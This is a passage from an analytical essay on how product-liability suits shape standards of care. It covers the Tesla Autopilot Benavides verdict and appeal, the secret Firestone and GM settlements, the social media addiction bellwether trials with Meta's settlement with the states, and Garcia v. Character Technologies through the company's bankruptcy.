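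Bloom let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages. But in *Tesla v. Banner*, decided in February 2025, a Florida appeals court had barred them over another Autopilot death after finding that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because her case had more evidence about what Tesla knew and could have fixed. *Banner* reached the appeals court before any trial, so Tesla obtained a favorable precedent without risking a verdict.

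In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed 33 percent of the total, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

Both claims that went to the jury were for strict product liability, as in *Borel*, so the jury could find Tesla liable without finding it negligent. The punitive award did require proof that Tesla had been at least grossly negligent, but it did not establish how much care would have been enough.

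### Which Tesla cases went to trial

The table lists the best-known Autopilot and Full Self-Driving cases in order of outcome. Both are Tesla systems that require a driver's supervision, and Full Self-Driving is the more advanced.

| Case | Person killed or injured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu | Driver | Tesla won at trial, April 2023 |
| Lee | Driver and passengers | Tesla won at trial, October 2023 |
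| Huang | Driver | Settled, April 2024 |
| Benavides | Bystanders | Tesla lost at trial, August 2025 |
| Maldonado | Passenger in another car | Settled, September 2025 |
| Story | Pedestrian | Settled, June 2026 |
| Mendoza | Driver and passenger | Settled, September 2026 |

The cases up to 2024 fit the private-information account, in which defendants go to trial when they have good defenses and settle the other cases. *Benavides* is an exception because Tesla chose to go to trial despite blameless victims, a road unsuited to Autopilot and years of warnings from a federal agency.

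Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026), possibly because two earlier wins had made it overconfident. If it expected a loss to cost $243 million, refusing made sense only if it put its chance of losing below about 25 percent, leaving aside trial costs and later suits. Tesla may instead have expected a much smaller award. Without punitive damages it would have owed $43 million, less than the proposed settlement, and *Banner* gave it some reason to think punitive damages were unlikely. The two sides may therefore have disagreed more about the size of the award than about who would win. The simplest version of Priest and Klein's formula leaves out this possibility because it treats the sum at stake as known.

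The driver's share of the blame also makes *Benavides* a poor guide to the value of most other claims. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing. The verdict should have raised the value of claims by pedestrians and people in other cars much more than that of claims by drivers.

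Tesla's later settlements involved both a person outside the car and a driver. In June 2026, Tesla settled a suit over Johna Story, a 71-year-old who was hit by a Tesla using Full Self-Driving while she was directing traffic after an earlier accident in Arizona. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes the September settlement over Genesis Mendoza, a driver who died when his car hit a parked fire truck.

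IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) attributes the Mendoza settlement to an earlier ruling in the same case. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed a fraud claim to proceed. He described the name "Autopilot" as misleading and held that Musk's public statements could support the claim. Tesla settled sixteen months after that ruling and a year after the Miami verdict, so either could have been the reason. Tesla had also been settling cases just before trial since before it first lost one. The settlement amounts are secret, so it is impossible to check whether the verdict raised them.

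### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

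*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several other business groups joined, makes the strongest case for Tesla. It argues that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out three features that were not customary in 2019: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product. The brief also notes that more sensitive braking could make a car stop for imaginary hazards and cause a crash behind it. A company may decide not to add one safety feature if doing so makes it liable for leaving out others.

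That objection is persuasive for the braking feature, which has its own risks. It is weaker for the limits on where Autopilot works, because a competitor already had such limits and Tesla had told drivers not to use Autopilot on the roads they would exclude.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court upholds liability, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

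If the appeals court rules on design or warnings, its decision would be the first federal appellate ruling on how far a company must protect people from users who trust its automation too much. A ruling only on the size of the award would add almost nothing to the standard of care. If the parties settle first, Bloom's opinions would be the only guidance on that standard from this case.

### What changed in the cars

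After the recalls of 2009 and 2010, well before *Bookout*, Toyota began fitting a system that cuts engine power when the driver brakes. A 2012 class settlement over the cars' lost value extended the system to about three million older vehicles. This is a fairly clear example of a settlement that made a product safer, although Toyota had already chosen the remedy.

Regulators have caused the best-documented changes at Tesla. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Tesla had started using cameras to monitor drivers in some models in May 2021, a month after the *Benavides* suit began. But the NTSB had been asking for better monitoring since 2017, and there is no evidence that the suit prompted the change.

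Tesla also stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing in early 2026, under pressure from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had threatened to suspend its sales. The verdict six months earlier may have made Tesla more willing to comply, but the threat would probably have been enough. Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Loses Autopilot Fatality Lawsuit; $243 Million Payout Set* (2026) wrongly says that a California court compelled the change.

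A regulator can keep investigating after a lawsuit settles. Story's death was one of the crashes that led NHTSA to investigate how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), the agency expanded that investigation in March 2026 to about 3.2 million cars. It had found that the system failed to detect common conditions that obscure its cameras or failed to give drivers enough time to react. Those findings remained public when her family settled three months after the expansion.

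### When secrecy cost lives

Other defects stayed hidden for longer. Parties can agree in a settlement not to discuss the case. A judge can seal documents in the court file or issue a protective order, which limits how each side may use the documents it receives in discovery. A lawyer who finds proof of a defect in documents covered by such an order may not be free to warn other owners of the product.

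During the 1990s, the treads of some Firestone tires peeled off at high speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. Firestone settled many suits confidentially and obtained protective orders for its documents. A Houston television station exposed the pattern in February 2000, and Firestone recalled 6.5 million tires that August. Federal regulators eventually linked the tires to 271 deaths.

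People outside the company also kept quiet. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that several plaintiffs' lawyers and a consultant had noticed the pattern by 1996 but did not tell regulators, because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would damage their cases. A ban on secret settlements would not have required them to report it.

The hidden defect at General Motors was an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in her Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer discovered that GM had redesigned the switch without changing its part number, so later cars were safer but it was hard for anyone outside the company to tell why. GM paid her parents $5 million under a confidential settlement in September 2013 and did not begin its recall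 until February 2014. A GM compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The Melton settlement delayed news of the defect by about five months, while people inside GM had known about problems with the switch for roughly a decade. But GM had also settled earlier cases in which airbags failed, and each confidential settlement made it harder for the next family's lawyer to see a pattern. Without the Meltons' suit, the defect might have stayed hidden even longer.

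### Laws against secrecy and the case for confidentiality

Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 forbids courts from concealing a public hazard and makes private agreements that do so unenforceable. A Texas rule from the same year makes court records presumptively open, including some unfiled settlements and discovery documents. Since 2002, the federal trial court in South Carolina has barred sealed settlements. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a national law, without success.

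After the Firestone recall, Congress required carmakers to report claims of death and injury to NHTSA. A confidential settlement does not remove that duty. GM submitted reports about crashes involving its faulty ignition switch, but the agency did not recognize the defect. Mandatory reporting of AI incidents would have the same weakness if nobody had the time or skill to study the reports.

There is little evidence on whether secrecy laws make products safer. In a 2004 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Reagan and colleagues found sealed settlements in only 0.44 percent of about 289,000 federal civil cases. The complaint remained public in nearly all of the cases with sealed settlements. The low figure does not mean that secrecy is rare, because most confidential settlements are private contracts that are never filed in court, so rules about sealing cannot reach them. In 2019, Reuters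 found that judges had sealed evidence about public health or safety in about half of the 115 largest federal mass product cases of the previous two decades.

Opponents of the South Carolina rule predicted that defendants would refuse to settle without secrecy and that there would be more trials. Joseph Anderson, the judge who had proposed the rule, later reported no increase in trials. But parties could still keep their terms private by not filing them, so the rule was not a strong test of the prediction.

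The law professor Arthur Miller made the best-known case for confidentiality in 1991. Companies hand over documents more readily when a protective order keeps them from competitors and the press. Without one, the parties would fight over each file, at great expense to the plaintiff. Some secrets also deserve protection for their own sake, such as a family's medical records or a manufacturer's source code. An AI developer could seek the same protection for its other users' private conversations and for test results that explain how to misuse a model.

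These arguments justify hiding particular documents, but not the fact that a product is killing people. It is often possible to disclose the danger while keeping the documents secret. In *Bookout*, Toyota's code stayed in a locked room, and Barr told a public courtroom what was wrong with it.

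## Social media injury suits: test trials within a mass litigation

Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google's YouTube face several thousand suits, compared with the several hundred injury and death suits Toyota faced when it agreed to its settlement program. Many of the plaintiffs are young people who say the companies' apps kept them scrolling compulsively and left them with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Judges cannot hold thousands of trials, so they schedule bellwether trials, test trials of a few cases that help lawyers estimate what the rest are worth. The first ended in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed or ran their software.

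### Two coordinated proceedings

More than 3,300 suits were pending in California's state courts in mid-2026, and another 2,600 in federal court, according to EducationHQ's *Google's YouTube settles over social media harm to kids' mental health*. California lets one judge handle similar suits from different counties, and Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court oversees the state group. A panel of federal judges sent the federal suits, filed around the country, to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland for all the work before trial. Rozen and Knauth (2026) report in *Meta settles first US case over school costs* that the plaintiffs in the federal group include state governments and about 1,200 school districts, which want the companies to cover the cost of students' mental health problems.

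Neither group is a class action. Each plaintiff keeps her own claim, must prove that the apps harmed her in particular, and decides for herself whether to settle. A company can pay one plaintiff to avoid a jury trial in her case, but this does not end the litigation, though it often would in a data breach case.

### Section 230 and the design claim

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. A girl who developed an eating disorder after watching dieting videos would probably lose if she sued Instagram for showing them to her. The plaintiffs therefore blame the product's design, including endless feeds, notifications that draw users back and weak age checks. The companies reply that these features only organize and display users' content, so Section 230 covers them too.

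The most important precedent for the plaintiffs came from an early appeal. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users add their current speed to a photo or video. Many users believed Snap would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour. The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design, and the trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230.

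In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision. It reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as a manufacturer with a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and that Snap could have met that duty without monitoring or changing its users' posts. The court did not decide whether the filter was negligently designed. Snap removed the filter about six weeks later, after years of criticism.

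As in *Dittman*, the precedent exists because the defendant won at first, which let the plaintiffs appeal immediately.

*Lemmon* binds Gonzalez Rogers but is only persuasive authority for Kuhl, a state judge. The two judges ruled differently in late 2023. Kuhl dismissed the strict product liability claims because she did not consider the apps to be products in the legal sense, but she allowed negligence claims. Gonzalez Rogers went through the apps feature by feature and held that some features could count as products. She also ruled that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of default time limits or nighttime blocks, but not those over poor parental controls or age checks.

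An AI developer would have more trouble using Section 230 than a social media company, because the law covers information that someone else provides and a chatbot's answers come from the developer's own model. Kuhl's approach may matter more to developers, because it lets a plaintiff who cannot persuade a judge that software is a product still argue that a company designed it carelessly.

### The first verdict

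The first plaintiff to reach trial was K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had started using Instagram and YouTube as a child. Snap settled with her about a week before jury selection began in late January, and TikTok settled a few hours before it began, according to Daily Journal's *TikTok settles 2nd social media bellwether case weeks before trial*. Meta and Google went to trial.

The jurors answered the same questions about each company. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) begins with whether Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram" and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The jurors then had to decide whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way. Further questions covered failure to warn. The jury found both companies liable on the design and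 warning claims.

The jury set K.G.M.'s losses at $3 million, assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, and added $3 million in punitive damages. The votes were 10–2, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a test that is harder to meet than negligence.

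Borel's family and the *Benavides* plaintiffs won under strict liability, but this jury decided whether the companies had been negligent. Its verdict covered Instagram and YouTube each as a whole. Some jurors may have objected to the endless feed and others to the age checks, so a company trying to avoid the same result could not tell which feature to change first.

Meta and Google asked Kuhl for a new trial and for judgment in their favor despite the verdict. She refused on June 9, 2026, finding ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). She also rejected their defenses under Section 230 and the First Amendment, as she had several times before. Both companies said they would appeal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

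### The cases that never reached a jury

R.K.C., a boy from Florida, brought the second case set for trial before Kuhl. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with him, but Meta refused. In July 2026, days before jury selection, he dropped his claim against Meta and received nothing from it.

Meta had a good defense in his case. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) describes the company's evidence that he opened his accounts about six months before suing and spent an average of 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 minutes on Facebook. While four companies were defendants, his lawyers could argue that the apps had harmed him together, but against Meta alone they would have had to argue that about ten minutes a day on its apps had harmed him.

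Kuhl then combined the cases of S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. TikTok and YouTube settled with both. Meta settled with S.J. and then, on October 30, with K.D.B. during jury selection, leaving Snap the only defendant. Snap settled three days later, two days before opening statements were scheduled, so the second trial never took place. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) notes that the terms are secret.

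The four plaintiffs had sixteen claims between them, one against each company.

| Plaintiff | Snap | TikTok | YouTube | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | Settled | Settled | Lost at trial | Lost at trial |
| R.K.C. | Settled | Settled | Settled | Paid nothing; claim dropped |
| S.J. | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| K.D.B. | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |

Thirteen of the sixteen claims settled, all before opening statements. In *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, Kitson (2026) notes that an early settlement keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. The lawyers for S.J. and K.D.B. had expected to call the chief executives of Meta and Snap.

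The federal proceeding followed a similar pattern. The first school district trial, over a suit by Breathitt County in Kentucky, was due to start on June 15, but all four companies had settled by May 21. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says the defendants had chosen Breathitt as the first case. If so, they settled even a case they had considered favorable two months after the K.G.M. verdict, although the verdict may not have been the reason. The next school district trial, for Tucson, is due in January 2027.

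### How each side shapes the sample

A judge can choose test cases at random, pick cases that seem typical, or let each side nominate some, often with a right to strike a few of the other side's choices. Lawyers tend to nominate their best cases. In *In re Chevron* (1997), about 3,000 people blamed Chevron for pollution around their homes, and the trial judge planned to try 30 of their claims, half chosen by each side. A federal appeals court objected that this would test the fifteen best and fifteen worst claims rather than a representative group, and it refused to let the results bind everyone else.

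Random selection does not solve the problem if only a few cases go to trial. Suppose every plaintiff has a 40 percent chance of winning. In four trials, plaintiffs would have an 18 percent chance of winning at least three and a 13 percent chance of winning none. Lawyers who saw only the results would draw opposite conclusions about the same claims.

Both sides can also change the sample after the judge has chosen it. Companies can settle the cases they expect to lose, and plaintiffs can drop the ones they expect to lose. In the Daily Journal's July report, the law professor Eric Goldman said both sides were trying to "curate" the trials and that settlements partly defeat the purpose of holding them. He thought it shocking that Meta had not written R.K.C. a small check to avoid the cost of a trial. The litigator Jessica Nall found the pattern less unusual and called the dismissal part of a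 "larger chess game."

Meta's refusal to pay a plaintiff who had used Instagram for a few minutes a day makes more sense for a defendant that faces many similar suits. Payment would have encouraged thousands of people with equally weak claims. Cigarette companies feared that any payment would have this effect. Unlike those companies, Meta paid plaintiffs with stronger claims.

Legal scholars mostly defend bellwether trials as a way to inform negotiations. Eldon Fallon, the federal judge who oversaw the Vioxx suits, argued in a 2008 article with two colleagues that they give lawyers a realistic view of a case and produce evidence and expert testimony that other plaintiffs can reuse. The law professor Alexandra Lahav argued the same year for trying random samples of cases, which would make the results more useful for valuing the remaining claims. Merck won most of the early Vioxx trials and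 still settled, so counting wins alone can be misleading. Nobody can observe the same litigation without the trials, so neither article could measure whether bellwether trials lead to fairer settlements.

### The states' trials

State governments have sued too, usually under consumer protection laws rather than negligence. On March 24, 2026, the day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, where child predators were active (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). In August a judge added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance, which Fortune (2026) compares to air pollution. Neither decision required a finding about how much care a reasonable company would take.

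A larger group of states had sued Meta in Gonzalez Rogers's court in 2023. Meta tried to stop the trial by appealing on Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on August 10, 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The dismissal let the trial go ahead, but the Ninth Circuit did not rule that Gonzalez Rogers had been right about Section 230. On August 18, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began a test trial on behalf of the group.

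The jurors heard from two former Meta employees and a psychologist. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified briefly on August 25 and was due to continue the next morning, but the parties announced a settlement instead. They had been negotiating for more than two years (Oregon Department of Justice, *Joint Motion for Entry*, 2026), but agreed only once witnesses were testifying in public.

### Meta's settlement with the states

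News reports valued the settlement at $12 billion, $17 billion or $18 billion, depending on what they counted. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* breaks down the agreement with the main group of states. Meta must pay $11.66 billion over ten years, plus $75 million for the states' costs and $459 million for older complaints about the sharing of user data. Another $5.02 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do, so the total is between $12.19 billion and $17.21 billion. A separate agreement with Texas for more than $1 billion brings the maximum to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

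Meta's payment over data sharing suggests how much a company can save by settling. It covers complaints from 48 states, including those about the Cambridge Analytica affair. Kitson reports that a New Mexico judge later ordered Meta to pay that state alone $25 billion over the same affair, though an appeals court could still reduce or reverse the order.

Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to change its products. Teenagers would generally be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists many of the other terms. Meta must hide like counts by default, offer a feed that does not depend on a user's past behavior, and ban some filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Within a year, it must also be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with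 a set level of accuracy.

These terms are far more precise than the K.G.M. verdict. The states obtained time limits and nighttime blocks through the settlement, although Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that injured users could not base claims on the absence of either. The settlement does not restrict the endless feed, one of the features plaintiffs complain about most.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data and can report problems to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, points out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Other companies could therefore copy Meta's time limits without learning whether they worked. The 1998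 tobacco settlement, by contrast, made millions of internal documents public.

Under the most unusual terms, Meta owes the extra $5.02 billion, and must tighten its limits on teenagers further, only if its rivals TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. They could do so through their own settlements, under a new law, or voluntarily with outside verification. If a state gives one of them better terms, Meta gets those terms too. A new app could undo the condition if it has at least five million teenage users who spend half an hour a day on it for four months in a row.

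A company that restricts its product when competitors don't may lose users to them, a problem Meta's agreement tries to address. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who became a child safety advocate, told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement could become close to a national baseline. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) is more critical, describing the terms as a way to pressure TikTok and YouTube at little cost to Meta. Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the agreement but doubted that the extra payments would ever come due.

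The agreement does not bind individual users or school districts, so their suits continue. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, sees it as a sign that AI developers will not have five to seven years to work out how to protect children. That is a reasonable reading of the politics, but no AI company has to follow Meta's terms.

### A rough price and an incomplete rule

The trials give only a rough idea of what the remaining suits are worth. If each of the 3,300 California suits were worth $6 million, the total would be almost $20 billion. That figure is almost certainly too high, because K.G.M.'s case was strong enough to win at trial and R.K.C. got nothing from Meta. The plaintiffs also differ in how long they used the apps, what illnesses they developed and what else was happening in their lives. The settlement amounts would help narrow the range, but they are confidential, and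 only the lawyers involved know them. Some of those lawyers represent many plaintiffs and can use what they know in later negotiations.

The legal results are more limited. Kuhl has ruled repeatedly that Section 230 does not bar young users from suing over an app's design, but other courts can consider her rulings without having to follow them. The jury made only a general finding and did not identify the missing precautions.

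An appeal in K.G.M.'s case could produce binding precedent on Section 230. A published decision by a California appeals court would govern the thousands of remaining state suits and probably influence the coordinated suits over ChatGPT. Until then, Goldman gives little weight to any bellwether result, because a ruling for the companies on Section 230 or the First Amendment could undermine the whole litigation. Federal courts would not have to follow a state court's reading of Section 230, and only the US Supreme Court could settle that question nationally.

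The appeal is less likely to define reasonable care. Appeals judges normally ask whether the jury had enough evidence to find a company negligent, not whether they would have made the same finding. The court might have to be more specific if it decides that the law protects some features but not others. Because the jury judged each app as a whole, the court would then need to consider whether the verdict could stand without the protected features, and its opinion might identify which design choices can make a company liable.

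Meta and Google could avoid that risk by paying K.G.M. a few million dollars, which would cost them less than many of their trials. But they lost at trial and still face thousands of similar claims. Nall thinks Meta wants guidance from an appeals court, and the verdict for K.G.M. gives it a case to appeal.

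## Character.AI: one ruling, then a settlement

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, brought the first lawsuit by a family against a chatbot company over a death. Unlike K.G.M., her case never reached a jury. A judge let nearly all her claims go forward, and less than eight months later she and the defendants agreed to settle. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The ruling in Garcia's case has therefore had far more attention than a trial judge's early order normally gets.

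### The suit

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its developer, Character Technologies, in November 2021. According to Garcia, Google's safety policies had led it to refuse to release a chatbot the two built there. In August 2024 the startup announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the startup's model and rehired both founders.

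Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. Her complaint says he became addicted within months, withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the chatbots.

Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. The same law firms filed a similar suit in Texas that December over two other minors, according to AEI, a think tank. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported three more suits in September 2025.

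### The May 2025 order

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in her *Order* (2025). At that stage she had to accept Garcia's allegations as true.

The defendants argued that the app was a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Florida follows the American Law Institute's 1965 rule, which mentions cars, water heaters and chairs but never defines a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and Conway likewise held that product liability did not cover Garcia's complaints about the ideas or expressions in a conversation. But she held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's complaints about its design, which were that it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms.

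This distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing anything a chatbot writes. It is harder to apply to the mannerisms Garcia objected to, such as characters stuttering and typing "Uhm." A programmer may have chosen those habits, but a user sees them only as words on a screen.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbots' output as speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared the chatbots with video game characters and social media without explaining how they were alike. Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes any expressive choice when a company leaves the choice to a language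 model.

Conway had postponed deciding whether chatbots' output is protected. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech group FIRE, objected that developers make expressive decisions whenever they train a model to give the answers they want. The objection is reasonable, and Conway could have considered it later with evidence about how the company trained its characters.

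On negligence, Garcia argued partly that the company controlled the app and so owed her son a special duty, as a hospital does to a patient in its custody. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for this, but found a duty on a broader ground. Under a 1992 decision by Florida's highest court, people whose activities create a foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it if they are in a position to control it. Garcia's allegation that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app was enough to support such a duty. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reasoned similarly about stolen data in *Dittman*.

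Such a duty could apply to almost any developer that releases a model despite a known danger. But Conway discusses it in only about two of the order's 49 pages and does not name any precaution that would have been sufficient.

Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway let two theories against it proceed. The first was that Google could be liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model came from Google and that Google had helped build it into the app. The second was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. For the assistance, Conway relied on the cloud computing that Google had allegedly tailored to the startup's needs. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), but there terrorists had used Twitter's services on the same terms as everyone else.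 Other companies that supply specialized computing to AI startups could face the same argument.

Garcia cited Google's own safety research to support her allegation that Google knew the app was defective. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and Conway thought such research could support an inference of that knowledge. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed out that Conway could not yet consider anything Google had done since then to correct the problem. The use of this research against Google illustrates Ramakrishnan's warning that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks, since Garcia would have had less to put in her complaint if Google had never studied the danger.

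Conway permanently dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the company had not directed its conduct at Garcia herself. The two founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway let them raise that objection again after Garcia had been given 90 days to gather evidence.

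### The request for an early appeal

The defendants needed permission to appeal before a final judgment. A trial judge may give it if the order involves a controlling question of law, there are substantial grounds for disagreement about the answer, and an immediate appeal could materially speed up the end of the case. The appeals court can still decline to hear the appeal. Judges rarely give permission. Bibas (2023) refused a request in a California warranty dispute, writing in *Memorandum Opinion* that "interlocutory appeals are rarely appropriate."

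Character.AI and Google asked for permission to appeal in June 2025. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology industry groups, backed Google's request. FIRE warned in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway's ruling could otherwise go unreviewed for years and that the trial court might never reach a judgment. Garcia replied that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential," but answering them would do little to advance her case, according to *Family* (Mealey's, 2025).

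In July, Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals judges would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations rather than a pure question of law.

Her first reason is sound, because even if the Eleventh Circuit had held that the chatbots' output was speech, Garcia could probably have continued with her complaint about age checks. But the test mostly concerns whether an early appeal would help finish the case at hand, and it gives little weight to other families and developers who need an answer. In *Wyndham*, the trial judge allowed an immediate appeal, and the resulting precedent on data security remained after the case settled.

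An appeal could also have brought the Florida Supreme Court into the case. The First Amendment question is federal, but Florida law determines whether an app is a product and whether its maker owes a duty. A federal court can sometimes send such questions to the state's highest court, a process called certification, instead of predicting how that court would rule. The state court answers only the certified questions and leaves the rest of the case to the federal court. Other courts in the state must then follow its answers.

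Florida's constitution lets its highest court take certified questions from federal appeals courts but not from federal trial judges, so Conway could not have certified one herself. California has a similar limit. Colorado's highest court accepts questions from federal trial judges, and one of the September 2025 suits was pending in Colorado. That suit settled in less than four months, before any judge had certified a question.

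### The settlement and the bankruptcy

The settlement became public on January 7, 2026. Conway dismissed Garcia's case that day and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. The defendants did not disclose what they would pay.

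The families' law firm then said that the parties had reached a settlement in principle covering every suit it had filed over injuries to minors. In its statement, which Legal Newsline quotes, the firm praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety and encouraged other technology companies to adopt similar standards. A court would not have ordered either side to say this. Menkel-Meadow counted the freedom to agree to things a court would not order among the advantages of settling, but outsiders cannot know whether the praise was sincere or a condition of the settlement.

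Completing the agreement took much longer than 90 days. In February, an Orlando law firm claimed a share of the legal fees and complained that it had not been kept informed, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Moen reports that courts dismissed the settled suits in October 2026, within days of the company's bankruptcy. The dismissals were with prejudice, so the families cannot bring the same claims again.

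Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12. It told the court that high costs and potential liabilities from litigation had contributed. The costs were probably more important, since the company would have lost money even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million.

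The bankruptcy makes it unlikely that suits against the company will produce further legal rulings. A filing automatically pauses most private suits against the bankrupt company, and injured users who have not settled must share what is left with its other creditors. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the debts at more than $50 million. On November 4, the bankruptcy court approved bidding procedures for a sale of all or most of the company's assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Buyers in such sales usually do not take on the seller's old liabilities.

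State governments have more room to act because bankruptcy does not usually stop them from enforcing their safety and consumer laws. Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### What no court decided

The table lists Garcia's main claims, what Conway did with each and what a trial or a later ruling would have had to decide.

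| Claim | May 2025 order | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability for design | Allowed | Whether the design was defective |
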